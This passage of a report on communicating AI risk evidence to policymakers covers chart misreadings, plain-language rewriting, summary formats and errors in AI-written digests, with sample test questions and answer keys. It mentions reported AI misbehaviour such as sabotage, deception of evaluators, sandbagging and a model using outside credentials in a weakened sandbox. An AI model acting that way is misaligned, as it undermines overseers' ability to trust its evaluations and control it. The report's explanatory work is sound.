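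Even readers who notice the 50% may think the model has an even chance of succeeding at every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A table of pass rates would show only a single figure of roughly 50% for these tasks.

*Test question:* A model succeeds in 50% of its attempts at a large set of tasks. If it makes three independent attempts at each task, what share of the tasks will it complete at least once?

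- A. 50%
- B. 87.5%
- C. 100%
- D. The 50% figure is not enough to tell.

The correct answer is D. If the model always succeeds at the same half of the tasks, the figure is 50%. If every attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. For GPT-5's pattern, it would be about 62.5%, assuming the model succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks.

This matters for judging risk because someone using a model to break into a computer may need only one success, while a company that relies on the model needs it to succeed nearly every time. METR runs each task six times, so it could replace the single rate with three columns, for tasks the model always, sometimes and never completes.

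The chart also needs a visible margin of error. Lee had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 to learn that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. The title should also specify that the tasks are software tasks in a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than projections from the chart imply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. These should make the results more realistic but will not stop people from misreading the scale.

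The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR chart, which compares how much people and AI models can speed up the training of a small language model for the same money. The human and AI lines cross at a budget METR calls the "expenditure horizon". The AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

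In this chart, the AI loses to humans beyond the crossing point. Readers will probably assume the opposite, because many charts of AI progress show a model rising past a human baseline. The Decoder's headline may add to the confusion, because "exactly when" AI becomes more expensive than people sounds like a date.

*Test question:* A model's expenditure horizon on this task is $3,300. You have $10,000 to spend on either the model or human experts. According to the chart, which would achieve more?

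- A. The model
- B. The human experts
- C. Both would achieve the same.
- D. The chart shows only when the model will overtake people.

*Key:* B. Readers who choose A have probably reversed the chart, as many of Fischer and colleagues' participants did.

METR could label one side of the point where the lines cross "AI is better value" and the other "people are better value", and print the dollar amount at that point.

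METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The Indian Express gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the line as suddenly getting about twice as steep. Readers may well confuse the line's slope with its height and conclude that the models have become twice as capable.

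*Test question:* What is 1.9 times as large as it was before October 2025?

- A. The models' score on the index
- B. The yearly rise in the score
- C. The number of tasks the models can do
- D. The amount of research Anthropic's staff do

The correct answer is B. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. After a year at the new rate, a score of 150 becomes 169, but a reader who chose A would expect 285.

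Extending the old trend as a dotted line would let readers see how far the scores have moved above it. The caption should also explain which uncertainty each range covers. Rodriguez reports a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up in Anthropic's progress, a broader judgement than the 1.5 to 2.8 for benchmark scores alone. An aide who saw both ranges without an explanation might think METR had contradicted itself.

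## Rewriting a report in plain language

Interviews and comprehension tests show which passages readers misunderstand. The usual way to rewrite them is in plain language. The international standard *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, 2023) defines this as communication whose wording, structure and design are so clear that its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Whether a text is plain therefore depends on who is reading it, and a page of a system card that is plain to a safety researcher might baffle a committee aide.

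### What ISO and US law ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) advises authors to find out, before drafting a document, who will read it, why, and how much time they will have. Authors should then choose the content ethically, which includes not leaving out anything readers need to know. A company that rewrote its risk report in clear sentences but dropped an unfavourable test result would not be following that guideline.

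The rest of the standard covers structure, headings, familiar words, clear sentences and evaluation. ISO expects authors to check the document as they write it, test it on readers and keep checking after publication, because good writing makes success likely but not certain. ISO judges plain language by how well readers can use a document, not by readability formulas. But it describes what authors "should" do and sets no pass mark, so two companies could both claim to follow the standard and publish very different reports.

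U.S. Congress' *Plain Writing Act of 2010* (2010) requires federal executive agencies to write plainly in new or substantially revised documents that people need to get a federal benefit or file taxes, that describe a federal benefit or service, or that explain how to comply with a federal requirement. Regulations are exempt. Each agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff and report on its compliance every year, but nobody can take an agency to court for failing to comply.

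The Act applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover private developers' risk reports or the state offices that receive reports under the California and New York laws. It probably wouldn't cover a federal agency's risk report either, since an assessment of what AI models might do neither describes a benefit nor explains how to follow a rule. A legislature that wanted plainer risk reports could borrow the Act's definition of plain writing, but it would do better to also require testing reports on readers, which the Act does not.

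### Which changes help readers

The most detailed evidence on sentence style comes from contracts. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other kinds of English, such as newspaper articles and academic papers, to find features that were unusually common in contracts. It then tested how well people understood and remembered contract excerpts with and without those features, in two experiments with 184 people in total.

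Nested clauses made contracts hardest to understand. In an example about severance pay from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the drafter starts with a payment, defines "Total Payments" in brackets, and only then mentions the tax that the sentence is about. The definition takes up 22 of the sentence's 47 words, according to University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2*. Readers have to remember how the sentence began while they read the definition. Moving such definitions into separate sentences improved people's performance more than any other change. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and unusual capitals were common in contracts but did not make them harder to understand.

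Plain wording helped experts as well. The same researchers later gave the task to 105 US attorneys, and MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* compares the results with those of non-lawyers:

| Share of the content recalled | Contract wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Non-lawyers who read the plain version did about as well as lawyers who read the original. An earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, found no sign that contract language hindered inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. A clearer report from a developer may therefore help even a regulator's technical staff. Even with plain wording, both groups forgot about half of what they had read.

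Rewriting a risk report may produce smaller gains than these. Ken Adams, who writes and teaches about contract drafting, argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams Drafting) that the lawyers read unusually bad prose. One excerpt contained the word "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, while 3,742 contained "negligence".

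Changing individual terms seems less reliable than simplifying sentence structure. In interviews led by Wändi Bruine de Bruin, 20 US residents explained eight terms from IPCC reports in their own words. They found "mitigation" the hardest, according to USC Dornsife's *Climate change challenge*. The IPCC uses it to mean limiting climate change, mainly by cutting emissions, but about seven of the 20 confused it with mediation or something similar.

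*Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) repeated the interviews with 24 Germans, using sentences from the German versions of IPCC summaries for policymakers. Participants rated "tipping point" 3.79 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, yet 13 of the 24 were unfamiliar with it. Seeing terms in context did not help much. The German phrase for mitigation scored 4.04 alone, but the IPCC sentence containing it scored 2.44.

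The American interviews led to suggestions for better wording. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) tested the new wording on 285 people, mostly students. A random half read the IPCC's sentences and the rest read the new ones. Everyone then defined the terms, and two markers who did not know which version each person had read scored every definition 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score was 0.54 for people who read the IPCC's sentences and 0.66 for those who read the new ones.

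Most of the clear improvement was in two terms, "tipping point" and "carbon dioxide removal". Understanding of "mitigation", "adaptation" and "abrupt change" did not improve significantly. The wording of the new sentences may partly explain the difference. From "removing carbon dioxide from the air", readers can learn where the gas is removed from, which many had not known, whereas "adaptation, like adjusting to climate change" only adds a synonym. People who read the new sentence about adaptation found it easier but did not define the term significantly better.

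Only 3% of this sample confused "mitigation" with mediation or negotiation, compared with 35% of the American interviewees. Misreadings evidently differ a lot between audiences, so a developer should find out what its own readers misread.

### Eight steps

1. **Name the reader and the task.** Write it down in one sentence, such as "An aide with an hour to spare has to draft hearing questions about sabotage." If different readers need different things, ISO gives priority to the main audience.
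2. **Put the answer first.** Anthropic left the ratings in its February 2026 executive summary to the last row of a three-page table. They belong in the top row.
3. **Replace or define technical terms.** Use an everyday word if it means the same thing. Otherwise keep the term and define it where it first appears, with the fact that the reader is missing.
4. **Unpack nested sentences.** Look for long asides between dashes, brackets or commas and give each its own sentence. Keep words such as "because" and "unless", which carry the logic.
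5. **Name who does what.** Passive verbs may not slow readers down, but they and long noun phrases can hide the person responsible. One item in Anthropic's table is "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions". A newcomer could easily miss that Anthropic lets some users bypass its automatic filters. "We exempt some users from our filters and vet those users by hand" makes this clear.
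6. **Keep the qualifiers that change the meaning.** Before editing, underline every word that limits how much, how often, in what conditions or how surely something is true. Delete one only if the sentence would be equally true without it.
7. **Test the rewrite against the original.** Ask readers the same questions about both versions, including how confident they are in their answers.
8. **Revise, and return the text to its authors.** They should confirm that it still means what they intended. An editor who changes a passage because readers misunderstood it may introduce a new mistake.

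### Everyday words with technical meanings

Some of the terms most likely to mislead officials are familiar words, because readers have no reason to look up a word they recognise. In this table, a "guess" is a misreading that seems likely but nobody appears to have tested on officials.

| Term | Meaning in AI risk reports | Possible misreading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How well a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend | Agreement between organisations, or compliance with a law | Guess |
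| Uplift | The extra help a model gives someone, for example in making a weapon | A general improvement | Guess |
| Sabotage | A model's tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, which in Anthropic's February definition could be accidental | Deliberate damage, probably by a person | Guess |
| Safeguard | A measure that reduces a risk but can fail | A guarantee of safety | Guess |
| Mitigation | A step that reduces a risk | Mediation | Documented among members of the public reading about climate, not among officials reading about AI |
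| Deception | Misleading behaviour that a model has learned | A feature that an engineer programmed | García Martínez's account of briefing UK parliamentarians, without a test |
| Scheming | A model's covert pursuit of its own aims | A sign that the model is conscious or evil | The same account |

Each edition should define "sabotage" beside the rating, because Anthropic counted honest mistakes as sabotage in its February rating but stopped doing so in April. A reader who assumes that sabotage is always deliberate will misunderstand the February rating but come closer to the meaning of the April one.

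A developer could check the guesses by interviewing a few officials, showing them a sentence and asking what the word means in it. Asking whether they know the word would not be enough, since the German interviewees rated terms as easy that many of them did not know.

### A worked rewrite

The passage is a 29-word sentence about Claude Opus 4.6 in the executive summary of the February Risk Report. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous "coherent" goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, "nor that its deception capabilities ...". The reader is an aide who must decide whether to ask at a hearing how the company knows its model is not hiding something.

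| Original | First draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "coherent" goals | consistently has goals | "Coherent" usually describes an argument or a speaker. |
| "nor" | a new sentence | The sentence contains two separate judgements. |
| "its deception capabilities rise to the level of" | it can deceive us well enough to | The verb shows who might deceive whom. |
| "invalidating our evidence" | make our tests for those goals unreliable | The aide needs to know what the evidence is. |
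| (no explanation) | If it could, we would have to doubt our first statement too. | The first judgement depends on the second. |

The first draft reads:

> We do not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently has dangerous goals. We also do not believe that it can deceive us well enough to make our tests for those goals unreliable. If it could, we would have to doubt our first statement.

This is easier to read, but comparing it with the original reveals three problems. The draft leaves out the risk of sabotage, so it denies that the model has any consistent dangerous goals, while Anthropic denied only that it has ones that would make sabotage more likely. The draft also narrows "our evidence" to tests for dangerous goals, but Anthropic relied on evidence about the model's abilities too, and its report has a section on whether sandbagging could have distorted that evidence.

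The third problem is what "coherent" implies. Anthropic was leaving room for a model that acts on a dangerous goal only now and then, and elsewhere in the same chapter it called occasional attempts at serious sabotage "plausible". An aide could miss this in the original, and "consistently" is not much more noticeable. The second draft states it:

> We do not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently has dangerous goals that would make sabotage more likely. It might still act on such a goal occasionally, in unusual situations. We also do not believe that it can deceive us well enough to make our evidence about its goals and abilities unreliable. If it could, we would have to doubt our first statement too.

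The second draft has 64 words, more than twice as many as the original, although its longest sentence has only 22. An editor who wanted something short might have written, "The model has no dangerous goals and cannot fool our tests." That sentence would get a high Flesch score, but it states two limited judgements as facts.

One ambiguity remains, which only Anthropic can settle. "We do not believe that it can" might mean that Anthropic thinks the model cannot, or only that Anthropic has not seen enough evidence to conclude that the model can. Most readers will probably assume the first, stronger meaning. If Anthropic meant that, "we believe that it cannot" would be clearer.

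A tester could then ask readers of each version, "Has Anthropic ruled out that the model sometimes acts on a dangerous goal?" The correct answer is no. If people who read the original answer correctly just as often, the rewrite's extra 35 words may not be justified.

### Precision, liability and false confidence

Technical authors often object that plainer wording is less precise, and sometimes they are right. In the experiment by Reinsberg and colleagues, readers scored better with a sentence that described tipping points as places "where it is too late to stop climate change". Climate scientists use the term for a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes and does not easily change back. They would want to correct the sentence, because the world could cross such a threshold and still limit further warming.

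Martínez and colleagues reply that plain versions of contracts can keep the same meaning. Adams points out that their excerpts left out the phrases lawyers fight over, such as "indemnify and hold harmless", for which a plain substitute might well mean something different. There may be few such phrases. The University of Texas article cites a study in which courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the words in a standard property contract. Risk reports probably also contain few terms that experts need and many sentences that an editor can simplify without changing the meaning. Keeping and defining those terms makes a report somewhat longer but no less precise.

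Company lawyers may worry more about liability, since a plain statement is easier to quote in court. MIT News reports that a second group of more than 100 lawyers rated plain versions of contracts as equally enforceable. This is only slightly reassuring because, as Adams Drafting argues, two versions with the same meaning should be equally enforceable anyway. An AI developer also faces a different danger, which is that someone might prove a statement in its report was false. But California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements as well as false ones, so obscure wording offers limited protection.

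Lawyers have good reason to watch for words that a statute defines, such as "catastrophic risk". Anthropic covers the legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so it can write its report for readers instead of courts. But its footnote on "catastrophic risk" belongs in the main text, where legislators who know SB 53 will see it.

A stronger objection is that clear prose makes weak evidence sound settled. The new climate sentences raised people's average confidence in their definitions from 4.40 to 4.84 on a seven-point scale. Most of the increase was probably justified, since their definitions also improved, but a risk report could make readers more confident without improving their understanding.

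A plain-language rewrite of Anthropic's survey of 16 staff could overstate its findings. "None of our staff think the model could soon replace a junior researcher" is plain but wrong. A faithful version would be "Fifteen of the 16 staff put the chance of this within three months below 50%, some of them only after we asked again. The other never answered directly." This is also plain, and it makes the weakness of the evidence easier to see than Anthropic's original account did. To check for false confidence, the tester can ask readers how sure they think the authors are. If readers of the plain version overestimate the authors' confidence more than readers of the original do, the editor has probably removed a qualifier that should go back in.

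## Cards, layered summaries and AI-written digests

Plainer sentences don't make a long report short, and they often add words. An aide with an hour to spare needs a shorter document, so someone has to decide what to leave out. The common ways of shortening a report keep and drop different things:

| Way of shortening | What it usually keeps | What it usually drops |
|---|---|---|
| One-page card | A fixed set of facts, such as risks and safeguards | The evidence behind them |
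| Standard form for test results | Scores and how the tests were run | Any overall judgement of the danger |
| Layered summary | The main findings, with a route to the detail | Caveats, in the shortest layer |
| Digest by a language model | The main points, roughly in the source's order | Limits on how far a finding applies |

### A card in place of a report

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do a realistic task better with a one-page card than with a full report. The team, most of whom worked at Nokia Bell Labs, designed the card after focus groups with 12 people. The top of the card shows the AI system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Below that, the card lists the system's benefits, pairs risks with ways to reduce them in a table, and gives details of the data and models and an address for complaints.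 A QR code links to the full report.

The 235 participants all lived in the United States and included 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the census by age, sex and race. Each person read a card for one AI system and a report for another. One system let supermarket shoppers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in a supermarket car park. After each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Two authors marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing whether the writer had read the card or the report.

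| Group | Mean quality with report | Mean quality with card | Mean time with report | Mean time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails, on average, than compliance experts who had the report. Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI made no significant difference to the quality of their emails.

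These gains are large, but the comparison favored the card. Bogucka and colleagues wrote the report to mirror the card's content in more words, so people who used the card missed little of substance. A card summarizing a 319-page system card would have to leave out nearly everything. The report was also short for a frontier AI report. Compliance experts read it and wrote their email in about ten minutes, so at 250 words a minute they could have read at most 2,500 words, even if writing the email had taken no time.

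The marking scheme also favoured the card. To earn a 3, an email had to mention at least two risks and two ways of reducing them, and a 4 required more than two of each. The card listed these side by side, so a participant could copy them from a single table. No criterion covered whether the writer had understood the risks correctly, so someone who misread a risk could still score well. The marks therefore measure usability for a task rather than comprehension. The two markers also belonged to the team that had developed the card, and may have recognised its phrases in the emails. Outside markers and a few questions with right answers would have made the test stronger.

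Some participants thought the card had too little detail. One developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert wanted fuller explanations. Among the public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% of the developers and 58% of the compliance experts. People who advised against a system were less likely to prefer the card than people who recommended one, perhaps because an objection needs more evidence. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace full reports, especially when someone has to prove that a system complies with a rule. They also cite an earlier study by Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short card about an AI model easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

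No legislators took part, and most people can easily imagine what might go wrong with a face-recognition checkout. With a frontier model, the hard part is often judging how good the evidence is. A table of risks and safeguards would have had no place for the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. For each danger, a card for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports should give the verdict, the main evidence for it and the biggest weakness in that evidence.

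### Standard forms for test results

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for reporting a model's test results. For each ability, the developer enters the benchmark, score, scoring method and how it prompted the model. Separate sections cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders.

The main advantage of a fixed form is that it keeps gaps visible. In the example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, every field for safety tests and outside assessments is marked "N.A." An ordinary summary would probably have left out safety tests, and few readers would have noticed. But a completed field can still be useless to a policymaker. The example for another model, OLMo 2, gives a safety score of 80.6 without naming the scoring method, so a newcomer cannot tell whether the score is good. Dhar and colleagues recommend usability studies with the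 intended readers to guide later versions.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built something much larger under a similar name, an interactive tool that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It has "Research" and "Policy" views because the two kinds of reader ask different questions about the same evidence. A reader can trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the exact test version, question set and scoring rule. The tool also flags missing settings and documentation, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a result, and warns when two scores may not be comparable.

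The tool's data give good reason to be cautious about any single score in a system card. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles between February and April 2026. (The abstract mentions 10 interviews and the main text 12 interviewees.) They learned which items people needed, which were only helpful, and where existing documents caused problems. Such interviews are a good basis for a first design, but they cannot show that the Policy view improves understanding, because people may misread the information they asked for. Showing an improvement would take a comprehension test comparing the two views.

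Both projects are about test results. An aide could use them to check a developer's benchmark scores, but not to find out how well the safeguards work or how dangerous the model is overall.

### The layers of the International AI Safety Report

A layered report puts shorter versions in front of the full text. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, begins with a single page of key developments since the previous edition, followed by a three-page executive summary. Many of the summary's paragraphs open with a sentence in bold, so a reader in a hurry can skim those. Each section in the body opens with a box of key information and also covers recent changes, the main challenges for policymakers and gaps in the evidence.

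Each layer is accurate, but readers who stop early get a different picture:

| Subject | Page of key developments | What the executive summary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Developers added safeguards after tests could not rule out that their models would help novices. | It is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. |
| Cyberattacks | There is more evidence that attackers use AI. | It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. |
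| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. | Current systems lack the capabilities to escape everyone's control. |

Someone who reads only the first page will come away more alarmed than someone who reads four pages. The first page lists what has changed, so it leaves out doubts that have stayed the same. Anthropic's system cards have the opposite problem if the Simula researchers are right that bad results are too easy to miss in them. Adding a sentence to each item on the first page about what remains uncertain would fix most of the first page's problem. Authors would also need to enforce a page limit, since official summaries tend to grow during review, as the IPCC's do.

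Many policymakers will see a third party's summary. Fattahi's (2026) summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published the day after the report itself. Its critical findings include that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools could be misused and that AI agents reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Neither figure is in the report's executive summary, which instead cites an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. Fattahi also writes that the report warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. The executive summary is milder, describing technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited.

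Bengio and colleagues added several of these features to make the report more useful and accessible, but nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how policymakers use them. Website statistics could show which version people open. A tester could measure what policymakers learn by randomly giving them the page of key developments, the executive summary or a full section, then asking them all, "According to the report, could today's AI systems escape human control?" If many readers of the key developments page wrongly answered yes, the authors could add a sentence there to correct the misunderstanding.

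### Tests in health and central banking

Health researchers have run trials of short summaries. A 2016 systematic review by Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues found only six completed studies of how such summaries affect health policymakers and managers. Participants found some formats slightly easier to understand than a full review of the evidence. One of these was the "graded-entry" summary, a layered format that starts with the key messages. But the summaries made little or no difference to what people knew or understood, or to whether they used the evidence in decisions.

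Six studies are too few to conclude that short summaries don't work, but here too people's impressions improved more than their answers did.

The Bank of England has had more encouraging results. In 2017 it began publishing its Inflation Report in layers, with a simple visual summary for the public on top. David Bholat and colleagues compared the visual summary with the Bank's traditional one in an online experiment on members of the UK public. People understood the visual summary better, and relating its content to everyday life improved their understanding further.

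The participants were not policymakers, and the Bank had an easier subject, because everyone buys things and notices when prices rise. An AI risk report could similarly describe what a cyberattack would do to a local hospital. This would help readers grasp the size of the harm, but it might also make the attack seem more likely than the evidence supports. A test of such a report should therefore measure readers' understanding of the probability as well as the harm.

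### Digests by language models

A language model can summarize a risk report in seconds and tailor the summary to a question from a member of Congress. Congressional staff already use AI for summaries, as shown by one that contained the words "Claude responded." The main danger is that a fluent digest will state a finding more broadly or with more certainty than the report does.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 AI-written summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary dropped the limits on whom a result applied to, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a description into advice. The summaries came from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.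 For example, one team of researchers concluded that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts for which a newer model's summary made a broader claim than any in the original. One prompt asked only for a summary, and the other told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

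| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to make broad claims, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. Lowering the "temperature" (how random the output is) from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, but most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

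Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists did better, as the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But the specialists were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have exaggerated more than they did.

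Some of these changes would not mislead readers. Writing "coffee does not increase" instead of "did not increase" is a small fault, but it counts the same as turning a finding into advice, so the percentages overstate how often a digest would cause a serious misunderstanding. The models are also old now, and the rates varied too much between them to assume the same figures for a current model.

Newer models still had weaknesses in June 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of texts including science papers and European Union laws with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness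 and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than people on coherence, so a more coherent summary was not always more reliable.

The gap in faithfulness was modest, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. An aide working late may also write a worse summary than the human ones Liu and colleagues used. But they also found that the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did, so a bad result on page 200 of a risk report may also come late in the digest. Human summaries were more reliable on claims that required reasoning or combining information, which an aide needs to judge how strong the evidence is.

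AI-written digests can also make claims that their sources don't support. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials, written by three AI models, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for getting facts and figures right. These averages are rough because one person did all the scoring. Summaries written for one audience were not consistently more faithful than those written for another, so there is little reason to expect that asking for a policymaker's version makes a digest more faithful.

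The test closest to policy work comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems claims about published policy reports and asked them to rate how truthful each claim was. The systems had six categories to choose from, including separate ones for unsupported and partly wrong claims. They chose the correct category 48% to 54% of the time.

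This result is a good reason not to rely on a model to check its own digest, but it doesn't mean that half of what a model writes about a policy report is false. The systems were judging claims, not writing summaries, and choosing a neighbouring category counted as an error. Random guessing among six equally common categories would be right only 17% of the time. Abdurahaman and colleagues also found that AI systems struggled to write complex, high-quality claims for the benchmark, and people had to correct many of them. A tester who asks a model to draft comprehension questions should expect to correct many of those too.

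An office also should not rely on the automatic scores that software vendors may quote. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested 13 models on turning research papers into policy briefs. It reports that ROUGE and BERTScore, two standard measures that compare a text with a reference version, failed to capture how good a brief was.

The text an office gives the model also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model could interpret a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study tested only one model and a small set of journals, but a risk report's executive summary may well have the same effect.

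When legal case files were very long, at about 256,000 and 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), every model in *Gavel* (2026) wrote a much shorter summary than people did. A 319-page system card would approach that length, with about 170,000 tokens at 400 words a page. An office would do better to have models summarise one section at a time. It would also do better to avoid extremely short digests, because *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries of science papers could be harder to read than the original abstracts.

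### A check for a busy office

An aide could run this check on a one-page digest in about half an hour. Nobody appears to have tested the check, but it targets the faults researchers have found.

1. **Start from the right text.** Give the model the relevant section of the report as well as the executive summary. Ask for a page number and a short quotation for every claim. Ask it to keep the original figures and tenses, which is more specific than telling it to be accurate.
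2. **Choose five claims.** Include the overall verdict and any number that the member is likely to repeat in public.
3. **Open the page and compare.** Confirm that the quotation exists. Then check whether the digest has changed what was tested, under what conditions, how sure the authors were or who reached the conclusion.
4. **Look for what is missing.** Search the report for "limitation", "however", "redacted" and "we did not", and look for a list of corrections. If the most unfavourable result is not in the digest, add it.
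5. **Remove borrowed authority.** Delete any recommendation that the authors did not make, or label it as the office's own.
6. **Label the digest.** Write down which model produced it, the date, the pages it covers and who checked it.

The digest sentences in this table are invented, but each contains a mistake that a model or a tired aide could easily make:

| Digest | What the source supports | What went wrong |
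|---|---|---|
| "Mythos 5.2 breaks out of its sandbox 3.1% of the time." | It used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of test scenarios, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. | The conditions are gone. |
| "Mythos 5.1 does not hide its abilities." | Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of this. | A failure to find something has become proof that it does not exist. |
| "METR confirmed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low." | METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. | Agreement with the verdict has become approval of the evidence. |
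| "The International AI Safety Report calls for mandatory testing." | The report makes no policy recommendations. | The digest has added advice. |

Asking a second model to write its own digest can reveal disagreements worth checking. Agreement between the digests is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because Liu and colleagues found similar tendencies in models from different companies.

Checking five claims will usually expose a digest with many errors, but it isn't enough to confirm that a digest is accurate. If four of a digest's 20 claims are wrong, an aide who checks five at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the chance is 25%. The aide should therefore check the five claims that matter most instead of picking at random, and should check all 20 if any of the five is wrong.

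## Whether better understanding changes decisions

A clear and accurate summary can have no effect on what a legislator does. A risk report affects a decision only if it reaches the legislator, she understands and believes it, and it bears on a choice she can make. Clearer writing helps mainly with understanding.

Suppose a finding matters to 100 legislators. A summary reaches 40 of them, half of those understand it, 70% of those who understand it believe it, and 30% of those who believe it have an upcoming vote or hearing in which they could use it. That leaves about four legislators who could act on the finding. If a rewrite raises the share who understand from 50% to 70%, the number rises to about six. These figures are invented, but they show how a rewrite could greatly improve comprehension scores and have little effect on legislation.

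Policymakers can also have good reasons not to believe a report they understand, or not to act on one they believe. METR's reviewers understood Anthropic's argument about automated research and still found the evidence for it inadequate. An official may accept a finding and correctly conclude that her decision should stay the same. Researchers should therefore measure whether decisions respond sensibly to evidence, not whether they move in the direction a report favors.

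### Getting legislators to look

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly varied the email's content (a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank) and how it presented AI (as a matter of technological competition or of ethics). This made six versions. According to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert versions came with fact sheets, and the think tank held a webinar for legislators that December.

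An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and competitive framings also did equally well. These are relative increases, so a 34% rise could be from about 3% of offices to 4%, or from about 30% to 40%.

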